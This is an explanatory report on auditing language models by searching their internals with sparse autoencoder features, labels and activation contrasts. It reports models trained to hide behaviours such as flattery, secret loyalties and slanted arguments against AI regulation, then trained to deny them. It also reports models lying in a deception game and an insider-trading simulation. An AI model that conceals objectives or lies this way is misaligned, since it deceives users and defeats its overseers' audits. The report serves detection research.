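# Keyword and Token Search of Model Internals for Auditing Language Models

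## What is being searched, and what an audit is looking for

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has an undesired behaviour or objective that ordinary testing does not show. Auditors can do part of this work by searching the inside of a language model for words. The internals of a model are numbers, but researchers have several ways of attaching words to them, so an auditor can look up a word such as "bribery" or "regulation".

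*Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper about training models to report their own objectives, credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the alignment audit in 2025, as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives that conflict with its developers' intentions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any hidden or unintended behaviour. Its test set gives a fair idea of what an auditor might face. It contains 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit to it. (The literature calls such models "model organisms", though "planted-behaviour models" is plainer.) Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may appear only in particular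 contexts, so an auditor who never raises the right topic will miss them.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, such as word search, read or change its internals. *Spilling the Beans* separates the question of whether a model has a misaligned objective from the question of what that objective is. A yes-or-no detector can answer the first question. Word search is better suited to the second, because a word can give at least some information about what the objective is.

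### The parts of a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, for each token in the input and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block reads the vector and adds its output to it rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, which is a medium size.

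The value or vector that some part of the model takes on a given input is an activation. Inside each feed-forward block sits a hidden layer, and one coordinate of that hidden layer is a neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the activation n of a single neuron as

n = g(x · w_in)

where x is the residual-stream vector coming in, w_in is the neuron's own list of input weights, and g is a simple non-linear function. The neuron then adds n × w_out to the residual stream, w_out being its list of output weights. So a neuron has two ends. The input weights act as a pattern detector, and the output weights are what the neuron writes when it detects the pattern. Both ends matter for search, because an auditor can ask what text sets a neuron off and can also ask what the neuron does to the output.

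The model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since every block adds its output to the residual stream, each token's score is a sum of contributions from all the blocks, as Ferrando and colleagues show. This makes much of word search possible. Multiplying one neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the tokens that the neuron directly makes more or less likely. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes projecting the whole residual-stream vector at any layer onto the vocabulary in the same way, as though it were the output of the last layer. Reading intermediate activations this way is commonly called the logit lens ("logit" is the technical word for a token's score).

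### Why features rather than neurons

Neurons are hard to use as a search index because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor who searched for "Korean" and found that neuron would learn very little from seeing it active. Neurons still have the advantage that they come with the model, and Ferrando and colleagues argue that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something on their own, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

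The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A calculation by Bricken and colleagues suggests that such neurons are close to inevitable even without superposition. Take four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token, and a model with a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron with two meanings.

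The standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths,

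x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's are constant offsets, all learned in training. The function σ sets low values to zero, so no strength is ever negative. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero strengths, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀, where λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, and nothing else in training pushes the dictionary towards entries that a person can read. McDougall and colleagues, who trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, used dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million entries and aimed for 10 to 150 active entries per token.

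Each entry in that dictionary is a feature, which many papers call a "latent". A feature has a direction in activation space (its column of W_dec) and a strength on each token (its entry in f(x)). Google DeepMind (2024) shows one that activates on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and seems to be about idioms. Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text. As with a neuron, an auditor can ask what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output, but is more likely to get a clear answer.

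Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. There is some reason to share their caution. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers. Another language model then labelled the features. In many settings, the labels predicted where a feature would be active about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The random models' features did tend to be cruder. They mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, did not grow more abstract in later layers. Still, a neat label is evidence about which text activates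 a feature, and much weaker evidence that the model has learned to compute anything with the concept.

### Four ways of searching by words

In this report, a unit is any internal part of a model that a search can return, whether a neuron or a feature, and a hit is a unit that a search returns. There are four kinds of search.

- A label search takes a word or phrase and returns the units whose written descriptions, usually the work of another language model, come closest to it.
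- A search by activating text takes a passage, runs it through the model, and returns the units that respond most strongly, either over the whole passage or at a chosen token.
- A search by promoted words takes a token from the vocabulary and returns the units whose output directions raise that token's score.
- A search by translation takes the model's activations on some text and returns words for them, either as a ranking of vocabulary tokens or as a description that a second model writes.

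Suppose an auditor suspects a chat model of quietly arguing against AI regulation, which is one of the AuditBench behaviours. The auditor could look for labels that mention regulation, or run a paragraph of a draft bill through the model and see which features activate. They could also search by promoted words, where "overreach" might be a good token to try. Or they could ask the model a neutral question about the bill and translate its activations from just before it answers.

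Looking up a label or a promoted word requires the auditor to choose a word, and therefore to guess what is wrong. The other two searches need only some text to run through the model, and they return words. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on this to give an auditing agent (a language model that conducts the investigation by itself) evidence it could see without first naming a suspicion. They ran 50 generic prompts through each suspect model, filtered out the token positions where the 50 strongest features had no common theme, and gave the agent those features for each remaining position. They also prepared logit-lens readings and written translations of activations from generic prompts.

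### What a circuit adds

A hit is a single part of the model, and it doesn't show how that part works with others. That requires a circuit, which is a set of units and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. In the regulation example, a feature for draft legislation would presumably be just as active when the model slants its summary of the bill as when it summarises the bill fairly, so the list of hits could look the same in both cases. A circuit would show whether the legislation feature contributes to the slanted words, and through which other units.

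Finding connections between features requires additional tools, so McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders. These are similar to SAEs, but they imitate what a feed-forward block does to its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear, and the researcher can calculate how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one. Repeating this across a whole prompt gives an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and, ultimately, the output. Bricken and colleagues regarded breaking a model into features as only a starting point for this sort of work.

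### The index and its price

The largest public index of units is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin. As of October 2026 it offers search over 50 million features and other vectors, by similarity to the text of their labels or by running the user's own text through a model. It also lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and its density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. The page for one feature, from an SAE of 32,768 entries, lists "Explanation", "explain" and "understandable" among the promoted tokens and gives a density of 0.012 per cent, or roughly one token in 8,000.

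A single query may cover far less than the full catalogue of fifty million features. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a search that ranks features token by token, but at the time it handled only one set of features per search, such as one SAE at one layer of one model. The catalogue also covers only models with published weights, such as Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so a company that wants to audit a closed model this way has to build its own index.

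The search takes little compute because somebody builds the index once and everybody reuses it. A label search compares a phrase with stored text and does not run the audited model. A search by activating text runs a short passage once through the model and the SAE encoder. Either should take seconds, and Neuronpedia caches the results of text searches. The user needs no specialised hardware.

The expense comes earlier. McDougall and colleagues call good SAE suites costly to train by comparison with simpler ways of finding directions in a model. According to the release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion parameters between them, so the tools for looking inside the models came to more than twenty times the size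 of the models. (The suite includes transcoders and many alternative versions of each SAE, and an auditor with one question about one layer would need only a sliver of it.)

Labelling is a smaller expense and has become much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (less than a tenth of a cent per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Even a very small model needs a lot of labels. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the SAEs researchers most often use for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features at each of twelve positions in the network, which makes nearly 295,000 in total.

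An index does not automatically carry over to a new model, because an SAE learns its dictionary from the activations of one particular model. Some of the work can be reused for closely related models. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs they had trained on the base models and adjusted them on chat data. Sheshadri and colleagues used ready-made SAEs from the company Goodfire on their planted-behaviour models. That is sensible with 56 models to get through, but if the extra training gave a model a new internal direction for its secret loyalty, a dictionary learned beforehand may have no entry for it, and then no search term would find it.

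## Searching the written labels of features

A label search looks only at stored descriptions, so its results depend heavily on how those descriptions were produced. "Deception" is an obvious query for an auditor, and it illustrates most of the method's difficulties.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the pipeline behind some of the labels on Neuronpedia. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens between markers and the strength of each activation listed underneath. They prompted it to write a short description of what the passages have in common. In one of the prompt's worked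 examples, the passages contain "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

When this pipeline labels a feature "deception", it also bases that label on web text, which might be news about fraud or plot summaries of thrillers. The audited model didn't write these passages, so they would not show it lying to a user. If the model has a feature that becomes active when it lies, the labelling model has to describe that feature from whatever else activates it.

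The short passages are another constraint. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context, and left those features for later work. Deception that builds up over a long conversation could easily depend on them.

### Scoring a label

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so language models check them too. A scoring model reads a label and some held-out text and predicts where the feature is active, and the score measures how accurate its predictions are. OpenAI researchers introduced the original version, called simulation, in 2023. The scoring model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should mainly distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, and they proposed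 several tests on that basis that need less compute than simulation.

| Test | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decides whether a whole passage fits the label | $588 | 0.59 |
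| Surprisal | Measures whether reading the label first makes the passage easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Turns the label and the passages into vectors and compares them | about $50 | 0.32 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding, which needs only a small model. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer would cost about nine times as much. They estimate that writing the labels costs $200 per million features, so fuzzing a label costs more than thirty times as much as producing it.

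SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a test much like detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives its formula as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where y_m is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if it isn't, ŷ_m is the scorer's guess, and M is the number of passages. In other words, the score is the share of correct guesses.

For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that labels had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for a randomly assigned label. The typical label is informative, but the scorer still gets about a quarter of the passages wrong with it, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both were similar to labels that people wrote.

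Even a good score has limited meaning, because the tests use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, while most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of text. If a label lets the scorer correctly reject 95 per cent of inactive passages, and the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, the scorer will accept about fifty inactive passages for every active one. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a label and a transcript alone that the feature was active, and has to run the transcript through the model to check.

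A scorer can also do well on some label tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, all from layer 8, the only SAE for which he found stored tests in large numbers. The language models that scored the labels averaged 0.838, recomputed from their individual answers. But Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token example passages around the point where the feature is strongest, so the ninth token is nearly always the peak in active passages, while the markers in inactive passages almost never fall there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a marker scores 0.979.

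Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had markers, so Chen had to reconstruct the markers from the scoring code. If the markers in inactive passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. It isn't clear that the scoring models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it was wrong. Still, the score of 0.838 is hard to take at face value because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

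Chen also ran a simulation test on natural passages, cut at random points to remove the position clue. Over 49 features, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So the labels carry information about where features are active, though perhaps less than the stored scores suggest.

### Labels that are too narrow, too broad or wrong

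The label depends heavily on which passages the labelling model is given. Many pipelines use only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, those passages led to a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Passages sampled across the whole range of activation strengths led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. This second label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters at least as much as to an idea, which the first label did not show.

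Sampling more widely can also make a label worse. For another feature, a broad sample led the labelling model to write a label about tokens that come before or after prepositions and articles, which is too broad because it fits much of English text. Its detection score was 0.54, barely above chance. With only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the model wrote a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Wider sampling scored better on average, but no single sampling rule is right for every feature.

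Some labels do well on one test and badly on another. One feature's label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fitted the description. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs also appear in many passages that don't activate the feature. An auditor with only the fuzzing score would trust this label too much. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

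### Matching the query to a label

Once the labels exist, the search is simple. A keyword search returns every label that contains the word. A search by meaning first runs each label through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the query and ranks the labels by cosine similarity,

similarity(q, l) = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

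where q is the query's vector and l is the label's. A keyword search for "deception" would miss a feature labelled "political lies", while a search by meaning would probably rank it near the top. The ranking reflects only how alike the two texts are. A bad label that happens to resemble the query will come out above a good one that resembles it less.

In *The Secret Agenda*, a preprint by independent researchers, DeLeeuw and colleagues (2025) searched about 16,000 labelled features of Gemma 2 for the keywords "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The features they list include one for deception and betrayal, one for political lies and one for secrecy in relationships. For Llama 3.3 70B they used Goodfire's SAE, where the labels include "tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "People falling for deception or trickery".

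A hit for "deception" can mean different things. The feature may respond to text about deception, such as a report of a fraud trial. It may respond to the word itself, and be equally active on a travel guide to Deception Island. Or it may become active when the model is deceiving somebody, whatever the subject. The auditor is usually hoping for the last kind, but can't tell from the label whether a hit is one, because the labelling model was shown only text in which other people's deception was the topic. The label "People falling for deception or trickery" reads like a description of stories, and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" could be about military history.

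### Testing deception labels against lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues then checked whether features with such labels are active when a model actually lies. Their main test is a text game in which the model plays the secret leader of a faction and wins if the other players elect it president. A prewritten transcript covers the first five rounds. In the sixth, the other players ask the model which faction it belongs to, and a false answer counts as deception. They tested 38 models, and at least one in every model family lied. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time, while Grok 3 lied in two of ten trials.

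The test of labels covered far fewer models, because SAEs were available only for Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama, 8B and 70B. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that features with deception labels rarely activated in these models during the lies. They don't give a rate or say how strong an activation had to be to count, so "rarely" is difficult to check. Their appendix even describes the three Gemma features above as "consistently flagged", and it is unclear whether this refers to the keyword search or to the activations.

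The result is still plausible. In the game, Gemma 2 lied by saying "I am a Liberal", which is not about deception, but the rules in the prompt mention deception and lying several times. A feature for text about deception should be active on the rules whether or not the model later lies, and there is no particular reason for it to be active on the lie.

The researchers also tried steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's activations while the model writes. If a deception feature drives the lying, turning it down should make the model more honest. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features of Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (maximum), and the model generally kept lying or stopped making sense. When they adjusted the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale.

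There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the model much less coherent. Turning "People falling for deception or trickery" up to the maximum made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect that the labels are at fault, and that some of these features affect how a lie is worded rather than whether the model tells one. They also concede that the features may be so involved in playing the game that nobody could remove the lying without also damaging the model's ability to play.

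The last part of the study used a simulated stock trader with inside information. The researchers ignored the labels and looked at the activations of many features together, using heatmaps and t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions with similar points close together. The deceptive responses separated from the compliant ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because "deceptive" in practice meant making the trade and "compliant" meant refusing it. Placing an order and declining to place one produce very different text, so almost any reading of the activations should tell them apart.

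The researchers had no paid computing budget, and they acknowledge that most models had too few trials for statistical significance. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, and a model that lies because a game calls for it may not be doing the same thing internally as a model that misleads its own user. The study is a good reason not to treat inactive deception features as evidence of honesty. It is much less convincing as evidence that SAEs can't detect deception at all, although its subtitle suggests this by claiming that current safety tools "are blind".

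### Contrary evidence from the same features

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered features from Goodfire's SAE for the same Llama model and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered two to four features at a time, choosing ones labelled for deception or roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Turning the features down gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories the researchers could compare.

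They also asked the model whether it was conscious, after a prompt that told it to focus on its own focusing. Its answer was yes in 96 per cent of trials with the features turned down and 16 per cent with them turned up. Berg and colleagues think the two results suggest that the features may relate to honesty in general. That may infer too much from the labels. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular errors, which needn't involve an intention to deceive. The gap of 0.24 is also between turning the features down and turning them up, so some of it could come from amplification making the answers worse.

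The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Berg and colleagues kept to a range of −0.6 to +0.6, which avoids the extremes at which DeLeeuw and colleagues saw the model break down. A question about a popular myth is also very different from a game in which the model has been told to win, and a feature could well affect the model's answer to the question without affecting its behavior in the game. Labels containing "deception" did lead Berg and colleagues to features that change what the model writes, which is a partial success for label search, but those features wouldn't necessarily reveal a planned lie.

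Either experiment is now harder to repeat. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE for the 70B model is public, so a group with the necessary hardware could still run it.

In a separate experiment on Gemma 2 27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares detectors trained on SAE features with detectors trained on the raw activations, across several categories of lie. The SAE features gave no clear improvement overall, but they preserved the signal in the raw activations. The experiment covered only one layer of one model. If this result holds more widely, SAE features contain information about deception that a detector can use when it has all of them together, and the failure in the game may come from the labels or the choice of features.

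### Relevant features that the search never returns

One of the exceptions in DeLeeuw and colleagues' steering tests is a particular problem for label search. When they turned the feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" up to the maximum, the model produced guilt-laden admissions that read like public apologies. This may have been one of the more useful features in the model for an auditor studying honesty, but no query about deception would have found it.

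A feature can also have no usable label. In Paulo and colleagues' sample, 15 per cent of the features in the large Gemma SAE never activated, which left a labelling model with nothing to describe for roughly 20,000 features in each layer. The share fell to 5 per cent with longer passages and to 1 per cent with text closer to the SAE's training data. An ordinary sample of web text might never bring out a rare hidden behaviour. Some features are hard to describe from the text that activates them but easy to describe from their effect on the model's output, so they need a different kind of label.

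Sometimes the owner of the index has removed the feature. Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, which were about 30 per cent of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. This makes sense for a public steering tool, but many of the features an auditor looks for are harmful ones. If a search of the smaller model's index finds nothing, the reason could be that Goodfire removed the relevant feature.

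Searches also miss features because labels are worded inconsistently. Two features that do nearly the same thing can get labels with no words in common. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) replaces free description with a small structured language for labels. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, and they were shorter and more consistent, which should make them easier to search, although consistent labels can still describe the wrong thing.

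*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) addresses wrong labels with an agent that proposes several competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them against each other. To test the label "deception", for example, it could use a lie that never mentions lying and a dictionary entry about lying. On Gemma 2 models and on the neurons of some specially trained sparse models, this produced better labels than a model wrote in one attempt. The system also looks for features by comparing activations on sets of prompts, and it found safety-relevant features this way without depending on existing labels.

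Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that steering a model with SAE features can work nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, depending on how the researcher selects and labels the features. SAEs had previously done poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, and many researchers took this as evidence against them.

Auditors can also start from a text and look for the features that are active on it, which avoids guessing how a label is worded. The AI company Anthropic describes an exercise in which three teams, each with access to a model and its training data, had to find the model's hidden objective. All three succeeded by tracking down the small part of the training data that revealed it. One of their techniques was to identify SAE features that were highly active on that data.

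## Searching by the text that activates a feature

An auditor can search for features by the text that activates them. The teams in Anthropic's exercise did this when they looked for features that were highly active on suspicious training data. This method works even if the relevant feature is unlabeled or mislabeled, but the auditor needs a text that activates it and will usually still read labels to interpret the results.

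### Ranking the features on one passage

The auditor chooses a passage and runs it through the model. At each token, the SAE's encoder turns the activation into a list of feature strengths, producing a table with one row per feature and one column per token. With 40 tokens and 16,000 features, the table has 640,000 entries. If 50 features are active at each token, only 2,000 entries are above zero. That is still a lot to read, so the auditor needs a rule for ranking the features.

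The simplest rule ranks features by their highest activation on any token. Neuronpedia uses it by default when a user searches a whole set of SAEs. One strong activation is enough to put a feature at the top, so this rule tends to favour features for particular words. Users can also select a few tokens and rank features by their summed activation on those tokens. In a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, selecting the title brings up a feature that activates on "Great" and may have nothing to do with the novel.

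Another rule ranks features by the number of tokens on which they are active. The token-by-token search that Lin introduced does this by default. In his demonstration on a text about Magna Carta, the top feature is active on 14 tokens and has a label about historical references. Counting favours features for a topic or a style, which are probably what an auditor wants from a long passage.

But it also favours features that are active on almost everything. Ranking by maximum has a similar problem with the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because features that activate very strongly on it can outrank the others. Lin's search has a switch that hides this token and a slider that hides features above a chosen density.

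### Discounting common features

A fixed limit on density is crude, because a feature just above it disappears from the results however strongly it responds to the passage. A gentler method, which at least one audit study has used, is to multiply a feature's strength by a measure of its rarity:

score = mean activation × log(1/density)

The mean is over the tokens of the passage, and the density comes from a large sample of other text. Search engines have long used a similar formula to keep words like "the" from dominating their results.

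Suppose one feature has a mean activation of 12 on the passage and a density of 0.2, meaning it is active on a fifth of all tokens. Another has a mean of 4 and a density of 0.0005. With natural logarithms, the common feature scores 12 × ln 5 = 19.3 and the rare one scores 4 × ln 2,000 = 30.4, so the rare feature ranks higher with a third of the mean activation. The logarithm limits how much density affects the score. The second feature is 400 times rarer, but its multiplier is less than five times as large, and the common feature would rank higher if its mean were 19.

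The formula gives an infinite score to any feature that was never active in the sample, because the feature's density is zero. The auditor therefore has to set a minimum density. Such features are not unusual, as the inactive features in Paulo and colleagues' sample show.

Discounting also lowers the rank of general features, because they are active in more texts than specific ones. In another demonstration, Lin searched with a list of words beginning with "z" and had to raise the density limit before a general "starts with z" feature appeared, since that feature is active in more texts than one for "zebra". A feature's density also depends on the text used to measure it. If a model flatters its users in nearly every conversation and the auditor measures density on those conversations, a flattery feature will look common and drop down the ranking, even though it might look rare on ordinary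 web text.

### Comparing two sets of text

The auditor can also filter out common features by running the model on a second set of texts and looking for features that are more active on one set than on the other. Features that are similarly active on all text will show little difference between the two sets.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built tools that compare two sets of documents by the features they activate. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE and marked each feature as present or absent based on its maximum activation in the document. They then ranked features by how much the share of documents containing them differed between the two sets. They tested the method on film descriptions sorted by genre and on answers that a model had written in different tones, so they knew the true differences.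 GPT-5 rated how well the top five features in each comparison matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), and the average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For example, the top feature for an "organized" tone had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

The method can find differences that an auditor would be unlikely to type into a label search. Jiang and colleagues compared the replies of the language model Vicuna-7B with those of LLaVA-Next, a version retrained to work with images. They found that LLaVA-Next sometimes inserts stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody", as in a refusal that ends "nobody likes a dirty talker". The difference between the two models was 8.6 percentage points. They also compared three recent models with nine others. This comparison used 3.5 million language-model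 tokens, compared with more than 25 million for methods in which a language model reads all the replies and proposes differences.

The method uses Llama only to process the documents, which a different model can have written. An auditor can therefore use it on a closed model, as long as that model's replies are available. In that case it is a black-box method, because the features describe how Llama represents the text and give no direct information about the internals of the model that wrote it.

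Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occur in the same documents more often than chance, leaving out pairs with similar labels (such as "dog" and "pet"). This method suits hidden behaviours that consist of a particular response to a particular context. In a collection of 1,000 texts, they planted ten with odd combinations, including Croatian text full of emojis and baseball rules explained in slang. The feature pairs revealed these combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. In the post-training data of the open model Tulu 3, they found that maths prompts in a special format co-occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that the model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

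Other researchers compare average strengths instead of yes-or-no answers. A common measure is Cohen's d,

d = (mean on set A − mean on set B) / pooled standard deviation

which expresses the gap in units of the ordinary variation between texts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Whatever the measure, a contrast picks up every difference between the two sets, including those the auditor doesn't care about. This problem arose with the simulated stock trader in DeLeeuw and colleagues' study. If all the dishonest transcripts contain apologies and the honest ones don't, a feature for the word "sorry" could easily rank highest.

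### Choosing features with a word list

A word list is a more targeted way to choose features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used one to look for features involved in reasoning. They studied a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. These chains contain many words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the researchers hypothesised mark moments when the model is reasoning internally.

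To build the list, they took problems that came with both reference solutions and solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and looked for words that were much more frequent in R1's solutions. They removed words that are common in books generally, then chose ten of the remaining words by hand, guided partly by linguistic research on how people talk when they explore ideas.

Their score for a feature i, which they call ReasonScore, is

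ReasonScore_i = H_i^α · μ(i, R) / Σ_j μ(j, R) − μ(i, ¬R) / Σ_j μ(j, ¬R)

Here μ(i, R) is the feature's mean activation near the listed words, and μ(i, ¬R) is its mean activation everywhere else. "Near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, because a feature involved in reasoning should also be active just before and after the word. Dividing each mean by its sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total activation, so a feature scores well if its share is larger near the listed words than elsewhere.

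The factor H_i^α penalises features that respond to only a few of the ten words. H_i is the entropy of the feature's activity across the list, scaled to be 1 when the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 when it responds to just one. Galichin and colleagues set α to 0.7. A feature that responds equally to five of the words keeps about 78 per cent of its first term, and one that responds equally to two keeps about 43 per cent. A feature that responds only to "wait" keeps none of it, so it can't score above zero.

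The researchers calculated the score on 10 million tokens of reasoning text for an SAE with 65,536 features and kept the top 0.3 per cent, or 200 features. They then read examples of each and judged that 46 showed uncertainty, exploration or reflection. So even with the entropy penalty, they accepted fewer than a quarter of the features found using their own word list.

They had two kinds of evidence that these features matter. First, amplifying some of them made the model reason longer and score higher on benchmarks. Second, they trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training in stages. None of the 46 features had a close match in the initial SAE, and only 4 per cent had one after the SAE was trained on reasoning text. After it was trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51 or 60 per cent had one, depending on the order of the stages.

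Galichin and colleagues see this as evidence that the features belong to the model's reasoning process. The pattern suggests that the features depend on the reasoning model, but a phrasing habit the model learned in training would presumably produce it too. The most useful detail for auditors may be that the SAE also had none of the 46 features when it was trained further on the reasoning model with only ordinary text. An SAE can lack a feature if its training text never brought out the relevant behaviour.

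Researchers can also use a word list to select features by their effect on the output. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) selects features by how strongly they affect the model's output of the word "wait", whether or not they are active on it.

### Testing the supposed reasoning features

A feature that is active when a model reasons could be responding to the reasoning or to the phrases that come with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two cases apart in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They used 22 configurations of six open models with different layers, sets of reasoning text and ranking measures. In each, they took roughly the 100 features that ranked highest when they compared reasoning text with general web text.

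The reasoning text came from worked maths problems or from a general set of questions with explicit reasoning. The researchers cut the texts to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum strength on each text. In most configurations, they then ranked the features by Cohen's d. In the 14 main configurations, the selected features had average d values between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text reasonably well.

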